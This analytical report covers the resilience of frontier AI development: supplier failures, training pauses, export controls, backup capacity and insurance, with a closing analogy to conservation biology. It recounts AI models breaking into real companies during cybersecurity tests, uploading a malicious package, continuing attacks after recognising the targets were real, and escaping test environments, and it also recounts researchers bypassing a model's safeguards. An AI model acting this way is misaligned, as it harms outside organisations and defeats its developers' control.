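The clearest case of a supplier failure affecting several frontier developers involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees that they had hired to make their models safer. Before new models are released, Irregular measures how well they can hack. In a typical test, it tells a model to attack a target inside an isolated network, as The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards for these tests to find out what it is capable of.

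Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a real website's address. The test machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they weren't. In a few runs, a model looking for the fictional company found the real one and attacked it.

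Nobody noticed for about three months. Then, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. By its account in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Three of the four developers then disclosed their incidents within a week of one another:

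| Developer | Date of disclosure (2026) | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems at three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | One outside company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems at three companies |

Anthropic's incidents were the most varied. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, extracted login credentials and got into a database that held several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

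OpenAI's case closely resembled the first of these. According to OpenAI (2026), its model mistook a real website for the fictional target, exploited a basic flaw and operated the site with passwords it found.

Meta disclosed less. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that, according to a Meta spokesperson, a mistake by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta named neither the model nor the company. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* repeats a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed something in the other company's internal systems.

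Google's incidents happened in May. Gemini was looking for information held by a fictional company that again shared its name with a real one. In one run, it guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In two others, it searched the web for the name, found passwords that other companies had left in public code repositories, and used them to enter those companies' systems. Google told reporters that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

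Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, but Google did not disclose them publicly until The Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had stopped and done no harm. Google had notified the three companies and the federal authorities. So for seven weeks, outsiders trying to work out which developers shared this weakness would have missed one of the largest.

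No fifth affected laboratory is publicly known. In August, Irregular refused to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). After Google's disclosure, a spokesperson said Irregular had notified all the "relevant labs" in July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Bloomberg's November interview with Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also names only these four developers (*Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so outsiders can't confirm that the list is complete.

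### One fault or several?

Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Lahav blames human error and time pressure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) finds this significant because one badly configured test is mostly evidence about a supplier, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about AI.

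Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees with Irregular's account. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Anthropic's report supports him, because it describes three different fictional scenarios. The open internet connection explains all of the attacks, while the matching name explains only some. This report treats the attacks as separate consequences of one common cause.

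The developers' models behaved differently after the common failure. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then persuaded itself that it was not. The unreleased Claude model eventually stopped, as did Gemini. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons, but the differences suggest that variety among models can limit the damage from a shared supplier's mistake even when it cannot prevent the mistake.

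Having several developers also helped to uncover the problem. It affected six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have a 65 percent chance of having no incidents to find. Anthropic had many more runs, and it searched them because OpenAI had published an unrelated failure of its own. Anthropic's discovery then led Irregular to check other customers' tests. This benefit depends on developers telling one another about their failures.

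Using a different tester would not have removed the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July 2026, and found 19 unauthorised events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them, and another developer's models were responsible for the rest. In one of its two events, Sol used an access key that the other developer's agent had left in public, so one line's mistake helped another line's model to misbehave. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events in October 2026, which involved a third tester, Trajectory Labs.

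Developers can spread their tests across several firms. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Anthropic is also working with METR, and few organisations have the skills for this work. If developers had to pass an outside test before every release, the loss of one popular tester could delay several developers at once.

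A cheaper remedy is a contract that lets customers find out, months later, whether their tests ran on machines that turned out to have a fault, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes. The tester would have to keep records of each configuration. Irregular's first remedy, according to Semafor, was to cut tested models off from the internet completely. This is safer but makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

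### When suppliers are also investors

A supplier can fail financially as well as physically, and several AI developers depend on the same companies for both equipment and money. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Nvidia has also invested in xAI and Mistral. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

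These investments could turn a problem at one developer into a problem for others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must keep paying even if its customers leave, which they are free to do.

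If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might cut its payments to its suppliers, and those suppliers might have less money to invest in OpenAI, xAI or Mistral. The fall in demand would also hurt those developers directly. Google is better protected because it can pay for its models with advertising revenue.

A default does not seem close. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, according to thezvi, and its revenue grew 45 percent in that third quarter. The commitments fall due over several years, but they make the company's survival depend on continued growth.

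Developers also share sales channels. Anthropic made 48 percent of its sales through cloud companies in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Those companies also sell competing models. Anthropic has warned that they could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic could therefore lose both servers and customers in a dispute with one of them.

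A change in ownership can also drive away a supplier's customers. When Meta bought 49 percent of the data contractor Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved work to other contractors because they did not want a competitor's partner to see what they were training on. Moving work away from one shared supplier may end up concentrating it at another.

### Remedies and their costs

A second chip factory would remove the largest single risk, but it is slow and expensive to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. It has since raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. The Arizona site could survive an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan. It would help less if TSMC's manufacturing process had a fault or the company went bankrupt. Developers would then need a different manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel, and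 would have to redesign their chips because each manufacturer's process is different.

Portable software lets a developer move its models between types of processor. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a shortage of one chip or a flaw in its design is less likely to stop the company. However, its engineers must write and test much of their code three times. In August and September 2025, some users got worse answers from Claude partly because of bugs that affected only one type of chip. The same factory makes all three types, so portable software would not protect a developer if that factory stopped production.

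Reserve computing capacity works faster than either, because the chips are already installed. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of a leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. If a 2026 cluster loses its value evenly over five years, keeping one idle would cost about $1.1 billion a year before electricity and staff. One cluster might be enough to keep a service running in an emergency, but not to replace a whole cloud company.

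Developers could get most of the same protection by agreeing to stop training during an emergency and use their training chips to serve customers. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for customers and half for training, and then loses a third of all its chips. The remaining two-thirds could serve every customer, with a sixth of the original capacity left for training. This costs nothing until an emergency, but it requires software that can switch the chips quickly, and it does not help if the emergency affects every site.

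Competition authorities could stop suppliers from buying control of several development lines, but existing merger rules may not cover minority investments. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

Stricter rules could also reduce the number of development lines. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars, and chip and cloud companies have been among the few investors able to provide that much. Without their money, Anthropic and Mistral might have had fewer ties to other developers' suppliers, but they might also have fallen too far behind to serve as backups. A more limited rule could let suppliers invest but deny them board seats, confidential information about competitors, and the right to cut off a developer's computing without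 notice.

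## Does the field carry on when one developer stops?

Besides being stopped by a supplier's failure, a developer can stop by its own choice or on a government's order. Both happened in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had six publicly known stoppages between them, which offer some evidence of how well other development lines make up for one that stops.

| Stoppage (2026) | Cause | Length | What stopped | What carried on |
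|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Export-control order | 12 June to 1 July | Service of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every other Claude model |
| OpenAI, summer | Break-in at Hugging Face, worries about the Astra model | Two weeks for most of it | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Service, smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Several weeks | Riskier training environments, outside hacking tests | Service, other training |
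| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Training of the most capable models | Service |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | One release | Service of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its own standards | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Service, smaller-scale research |

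None of these six incidents stopped a whole development line. Five affected training, testing or release, where customers don't notice a disruption at first. The sixth removed two models from service, but their developer kept selling others. The year's incidents therefore show only how the field copes with partial stoppages, which are much easier to absorb than the loss of a developer.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

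Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. On 12 June, the US government responded to their report by ordering Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

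Customers had substitutes throughout the suspension. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) reports that all the other Claude models stayed available. Many users therefore didn't have to change developer. Anthropic also tested competing models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable had identified. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension removed little hacking ability from the market.

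This was an easy test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few customers could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

Buying Fable through a different company did not help. Vercel, which sells access to many developers' models through one gateway, also suspended Fable for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in InfoCom's Greek news report *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) that using several clouds gives no protection against a government's decision about the model's developer.

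The model that came back was also slightly less useful, because Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

### Pauses in training and release

OpenAI's summer pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold as well, and that run started on 28 August.

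OpenAI also worried that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model for that reason. The delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. The new monitoring is a longer-lasting burden, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it checks.

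Anthropic paused some of its work in the same period, after finding that Claude had broken into three organisations during Irregular's tests. The company stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

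OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It didn't announce the resumption until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For those three weeks, outsiders counting active development lines could have wrongly left out OpenAI.

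OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which stopped a single release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers kept their existing models, and OpenAI did not fall behind its competitors, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships in November.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is moving staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and that it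 now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Outsiders can't check the length of this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because its stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

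### Were the stoppages independent?

The June suspension had its own cause, but the two summer pauses were not independent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces both to AI agents that took unauthorised action on the internet during tests. Anthropic also found its incident in a search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted.

Timing alone would be weaker evidence. Suppose one developer pauses for two weeks and another for four, each at a random point in the year. The pauses overlap if the longer one starts less than four weeks before the shorter one starts, or less than two weeks after. That is a six-week window in a 52-week year, so the pauses would overlap by chance about 12 percent of the time.

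The underlying cause is that several developers' models became good at breaking into computer systems within a few months of one another, as the incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* suggest. Developers with equally capable models run into the same dangers at about the same time, even if they share no suppliers or data. A new developer with similarly capable models might have had to pause that summer too, while one a few months behind could have carried on and met the problem later.

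Anthropic said no incident prompted its November delay, but the delay was not entirely separate from earlier events. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower development, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

In the beta-factor model, this evidence suggests a high β for pauses in training, but it gives little indication of β for service, because neither company stopped serving its other models.

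### How far would capability fall back?

If the leading development line vanished, users would have to rely on the second-best. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks.

If the lead changed hands exactly every seven weeks, a leader that disappeared on a random day would on average have been three and a half weeks from losing its position, so the field would be set back by about that long. The real setback is probably longer, because some leads last much longer than seven weeks and a random day is more likely to fall in a long one.

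The loss of every American line would be more serious. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about four months. The two figures measure different things, and Amodei competes with the Chinese developers and wants the United States to stay ahead of them. On either estimate, the surviving models would be less than a year behind. The shortage of computing would be a bigger problem, since China has about a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

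A developer can also have a longer lead in one skill than an overall ranking shows. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Such leads may not last. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that by the time Fable 5 returned, a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

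These gaps show how far behind the other developers would be when the leader stopped, but they are a weak guide to how fast those developers would progress afterward. If some of them keep up partly by distilling the leader's models, as Anthropic alleges, they would progress more slowly after the leader stopped.

### What a backup needs

A competitor with an equally good model can replace a lost line only if it has enough spare computing capacity. Suppose developer A serves 40 percent of all requests, B and C serve 30 percent each, and all three use 80 percent of their capacity. If A stops, B and C can each take on another 7.5 percent of all requests. Together they cover 15 of A's 40 percentage points, so a quarter of all requests go unanswered.

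In general, the surviving developers can absorb the loss of a line with market share s only if they normally use no more than 1 − s of their capacity. In this example, B and C would have to keep 40 percent of their chips free. With ten equal developers, each would need only 10 percent free. Extra lines therefore reduce the spare capacity needed, a benefit that the formula pⁿ leaves out.

A developer's ability to take on more users depends on more than chips. OpenAI attributes one ChatGPT outage to an overload in the system that authorises users' requests. A brief disruption showed that the system had too little spare capacity, and automatic retries made the overload worse. A sudden influx of another developer's customers could also overload such a system. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity went down on the same morning as ChatGPT. The news site TechCrunch speculated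 that people leaving ChatGPT might have overwhelmed the other two.

The backup's developer also needs permission to serve the users. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A European hospital that uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT in reserve could lose both to one American order. A reserve model from Mistral, or an open-weights model on its own computers, would reduce that risk. The hospital would also need a data-protection agreement with the second developer before sending it patient records.

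Finally, the customer's software has to be able to switch models. Sending a request to a different model is easy, but instructions written for one model may work badly with another. When Fable 5 rejects a request, Anthropic can automatically pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic controls both models. A customer switching between developers has to build and test its own fallback.

All three conditions have to hold at once. Suppose the chances that the backup has capacity, permission and working software are 80, 90 and 70 percent, independently of one another. The chance that all three hold is then about 50 percent. If each line has a 10 percent chance of stopping in a year, a second line should reduce the customer's risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. With these obstacles, it reduces the risk only to about 5.5 percent. (All these inputs are illustrative.)

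### Why insurers worry about a shared model

Insurance can pay for the losses that remain, but it works best when clients' losses come at different times. Take an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average, it pays $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a year is below 0.2 percent. If all the clients rely on one model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

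The average is the same, but the second insurer needs access to far more money. If its clients split equally among five independent models, failures would be more frequent, as with the five hospitals, but each would cost only $200 million.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the insurers that had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not bear thousands of claims at once from a single mistake by an AI provider.

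A software failure has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent.

Many policies against computer outages have a waiting period of around 8 to 12 hours and pay nothing for shorter outages. Many also exclude losses caused by government orders. A business that lost money during the Fable suspension might therefore have been uninsured. Insurers could encourage diversity by asking clients which models they use and charging less to those with a tested backup from another development line.

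### Ways to prepare, and their costs

The remedy most within a customer's control is a contract with two developers. The customer pays for a second set of tests and security checks, and may lose a bulk discount. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year and lowers the risk of losing service from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. The second contract is then worth the money if a stoppage would cost the customer more than about $2.2 million. Sending a small part of everyday work to the second model is a good way to test whether the switch works.

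Archiving a model's weights would protect the service if its developer went bankrupt. The developer could deposit the weights and the software that runs them with a trusted third party, which would release them to a successor under agreed conditions. Storage costs almost nothing, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. Security is expensive because every extra copy is another target for thieves, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better. The archive would not preserve the staff who could develop the next model, and competitors would probably overtake the archived model within months.

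An agreement to transfer computing capacity would deal with the shortage in the example above. If A goes bankrupt but its data centres still work, its chips could run B's and C's models, providing 50 points of capacity, twice the shortfall. Cloud companies could write this into their contracts, although the agreement would need to satisfy competition authorities and A's creditors. B and C would also have to prepare their software for A's chips in advance.

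None of these measures would have kept Fable 5 in service, because the government had restricted the model itself. Anthropic proposes a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is, which could help governments reserve immediate bans for the worst cases. Giving hospitals and other essential users a few days' notice would make a ban less disruptive, but would leave a dangerous model running for longer.

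### When stopping is the right decision

A safety pause stops development, but it may be the best thing a developer can do. If OpenAI had kept training in September despite a known way out of its research environment, it would have avoided an interruption but increased the danger. A plan to keep the field running should therefore protect the service people depend on without pressuring a developer to resume training.

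When the leading developer pauses and its competitors carry on, the frontier stands still only until a competitor catches up or the pause ends, whichever comes first. If the leader is three weeks ahead and pauses for six, the pause delays the frontier by only three weeks, and then a competitor moves in front. Small gaps between developers make a lost leader easy to replace, but they also limit how much a leader can slow the field by stopping alone.

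The pause still has some value. The developer can use all six weeks to make its own models safer, and others may follow its example. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's November essay within hours, but according to UA.News they proposed flexible limits on how capable AI may become rather than a matching pause. Amodei wants Congress to make such measures compulsory. If every American developer stopped for six weeks and the nearest Chinese developer were six months behind, the frontier would not advance during that time.

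## How do conservation biologists decide how many populations are enough?

A developer that goes bankrupt, unlike one that pauses, may not be able to start again. Planning for permanent losses means deciding how many development lines to start with, how long they have to last, and whether new ones will replace those that disappear. Conservation biologists have worked on the same questions for rare animals and plants since around 1980 and still disagree about some of the answers.

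### The minimum viable population

In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, despite the foreseeable effects of chance and natural catastrophes. Shaffer called both figures tentative and arbitrary, because society as well as science has to decide how much risk to accept (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011, *Minimum viable populations*). Most later biologists settled for a 95 percent chance over 50 to 100 years.

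These standards differ more than they seem to. If the risk is the same every year, Shaffer's standard allows a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 100,000. A standard of a 95 percent chance of surviving 100 years allows about 1 in 2,000, fifty times as much. Biologists have to choose a time span and a probability before they can say how many animals are enough.

Shaffer named four kinds of chance. The black-footed ferret, a North American predator that lives in prairie dog burrows and eats little else, has faced all of them:

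- Demographic chance is luck in individual births and deaths. If a population produces only five kits in a year, there is a 6 percent chance that they are all the same sex. With 30 kits, the chance is about 1 in 500 million.
- Environmental chance is the difference between good and bad years. A drought that kills prairie dogs leaves every ferret in the area short of food.
- Genetic chance is the random loss of gene variants in a small population, together with the effects of inbreeding.
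- Catastrophes are rare events that kill much of a population at once. The last wild population, near Meeteetse in Wyoming, had 129 ferrets in 1984. After outbreaks of distemper and plague, biologists took the last 18 into captivity.

A larger population is excellent protection against the first kind of chance, but it may be no protection at all against the last.

### A viability analysis, step by step

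Most estimates of a minimum viable population come from a population viability analysis, a computer simulation of births and deaths. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Species Status Assessment Report for the Black-footed Ferret (Mustela nigripes)* (2019) has many of the numbers an analyst would need to run one for the ferret.

The analyst first collects birth and survival rates. A ferret litter averages 3.5 kits. In the Conata Basin in South Dakota, 70 percent of young females, 50 percent of adult females and 38 percent of males survive each year. The analyst also needs to know how much these rates vary between years, how often catastrophes happen, and how many animals the habitat can feed. The agency's guideline is that 1,800 hectares of black-tailed prairie dog colonies can support about 20 breeding females and 10 males.

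Next, the program simulates a year. On average, ten females would have 35 kits, about half of them female. Around 12 of those young females and five of the adults would survive, making 17 females the following spring. This is optimistic, because some females don't breed and some kits die before autumn. The program replaces these averages with separate random draws for each female's litter size, each kit's sex, and each animal's survival. It also randomly draws the year's weather, which raises or lowers all survival rates together, and whether a catastrophe strikes. If the total exceeds what the habitat can feed, the program removes the surplus.

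The program repeats this for every year in the chosen period, then runs the simulation thousands of times. A survival curve shows the share of runs that still have living animals after each year. The analyst draws a curve for each starting size and looks for the smallest starting population that survives to the end in at least 95 percent of runs.

The threshold accounts only for the threats included in the model. In 2004, the Conservation Breeding Specialist Group simulated ferret populations of different sizes, but its model did not explicitly include plague, which has destroyed most of the ferret populations lost since then. Suppose plague kills every ferret at a site in 5 percent of years. The population there would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting 20 years, even if it started with thousands of ferrets. No starting size at a single site would meet the 95 percent standard, so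 an analyst who added plague would have to count sites instead of ferrets.

The agency based its own minimum of 30 breeding adults per population on the Meeteetse population, not on a simulation. Meeteetse averaged about 25 breeding adults while biologists studied it, and they assumed it had lasted a long time. Disease then ended that population within a few years, so it is weak evidence for a safe minimum. The agency defends its number by arguing that plague control and enough habitat matter more to the ferret than an exact population size.

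### From 50 to 5,000

Ian Franklin proposed a shortcut in 1980 that needs no simulation. Under his 50/500 rule, a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variation to go on evolving. The effective size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and steady numbers, that would lose variation at the same rate. Each generation loses a share of its variation equal to

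1 / (2Nₑ)

A population loses 1 percent of its genetic variation per generation when its effective size (Nₑ) is 50, and 0.1 percent when it is 500. Franklin estimated that new mutations would replace what the population loses at the lower rate.

Real populations have families of unequal size and numbers that fluctuate, so they lose genetic variation as fast as a smaller, idealized population, whose size is called the effective size. Similarly, correlated AI development lines protect less well than the same number of independent ones. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues, 2010) reports that the effective size averages about a tenth of the number of adults, so an effective size of 500 takes about 5,000 adults. Some researchers later raised the target effective size from 500 to 5,000, which would take about 50,000 adults.

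The ferret shows that a population below these thresholds doesn't necessarily die out right away. All living black-footed ferrets descend from the genetic equivalent of seven animals. Even so, captive ferrets had produced about 8,000 kits by the time of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Black-footed Ferret Recovery Plan* (2013). The plan did not count genetic fitness as a threat as long as biologists managed breeding carefully. By 2019, a smaller share of captive females was giving birth, and the agency listed declining genetic fitness among the ferret's four main problems. The ferret's history fits Lande's argument in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* (1988) that births and deaths usually matter more immediately than genetics in setting a minimum population size.

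Traill and colleagues argue that 5,000 adults should be the general minimum. Besides the genetic calculation, they cite simulations of 102 vertebrate species with a median minimum of 5,816 and a review of 212 species with a median of 4,169. They also argue that a general minimum is practical, because biologists in poor countries rarely have the data for a proper analysis and species may disappear while they wait. They estimate that a population of a few hundred has only about an even chance of lasting a century.

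Flather and colleagues reply that a median across species is a poor guide to any single species. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, even after adjustment to a common standard. Among 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically 15 times the lowest. The data behind the estimates were also limited. Biologists had followed half of the 102 vertebrate populations for less than two generations, and the researchers had extrapolated the results to 40 generations.

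Another objection is that some estimates include populations that were already shrinking, which raises the minimum. Across 1,198 species, the median minimum viable population was 1,181 individuals, but it fell to 355 when Flather and colleagues kept only the stable populations. If hunting or habitat loss is driving a species down, a larger starting population only delays extinction unless people remove the cause. Passenger pigeons, for example, died out even though North America once had 3 to 5 billion of them.

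Flather's group has the stronger argument about a universal number, because estimates that vary a hundredfold within some species can't support one. But the two sides partly agree, since Flather's group also suspects that most species need thousands of individuals, spread over several populations.

### Three principles and a recovery plan

In 2000 Shaffer and Bruce Stein proposed three principles for protecting a species: representation, resiliency and redundancy. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now uses them in its assessments. Resiliency is a population's ability to recover from ordinary bad years, which depends mainly on its size and growth. Redundancy means having enough populations, far enough apart, that one catastrophe can't destroy them all. Representation is the variety among populations in genes and habitat, which gives a species a better chance of adapting to something new.

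A species can have one of these without the others. Twenty tiny colonies have redundancy but little resiliency, and twenty large colonies of nearly identical animals lack representation.

The ferret recovery plan turns the principles into conditions that the species has to meet for at least three years:

| Condition | To move from "endangered" to "threatened" | To leave the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wild populations | 10 | 30 |
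| Breeding adults in the wild | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| States with ferrets, out of 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Breeding adults in the smallest population | 30 | 30 |
| Populations with at least 100 breeding adults | No requirement | 10 |
| Populations living among the two less common kinds of prairie dog | 3 | 5 |
| Captive adults, in at least three facilities | 280 | 280 |

The plan calls for many scattered populations mainly so that one epidemic is unlikely to hit several at once. Spreading them over several states also reduces the damage any one government can do by allowing people to poison or shoot prairie dogs. The plan describes its criteria as biologically reasonable and logistically achievable, so the round numbers partly reflect what the agency thought it could manage. The agency estimated the plan's cost at $151 million over 30 years.

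The species is far from meeting these conditions. By 2018, biologists had released ferrets at 29 sites, but only 14 still had any. The agency counted about 340 wild ferrets, and only five sites had ever reached 30 breeding adults.

### Why refounding can matter more than the starting count

The ferret has survived in the wild because people keep reintroducing it. Richard Levins described this process mathematically in 1969 with a model of a metapopulation, a set of separate populations that can resettle one another's empty sites.

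Let p be the share of suitable sites that are occupied, e the rate at which occupied sites fail, and c the rate at which each occupied site sends out founders. A share 1 − p of those founders reach an empty site. The occupied share therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

The first term counts new settlements and the second counts failures. They balance when c(1 − p) = e, which gives

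p = 1 − e/c

If sites fail at a rate of 0.1 a year and each sends out founders at a rate of 0.4 a year, three-quarters of the sites end up occupied, whether a few or nearly all of them were occupied at the start. If the founding rate is no higher than the failure rate, the whole metapopulation dies out.

Levins's equation suits a very large number of sites. When there are only a few, they can all fail by chance before any are resettled. The next table uses the same two rates for a limited number of sites, with each failure and resettlement happening at random. The last column adds a disaster that empties every site, on average once every 50 years. All the rates are assumptions.

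| Sites | Occupied at the start | Refounding | Average time until all are empty | The same, with shared disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | No | 23 years | 17 years |
| 10 | 10 | No | 29 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | 131 years | 35 years |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 147 years | 39 years |

Doubling the number of sites adds only six years if empty sites are never refounded. Refounding makes five sites last more than six times as long, and starting with two occupied sites instead of five makes little difference. But if a disaster can empty every site, no survivors remain to refound them, and the average survival time can never exceed 50 years, however many sites there are or however fast settlers spread. A drought across the whole region does similar harm even if it kills no population outright, because all the sites run short of founders in the same year.

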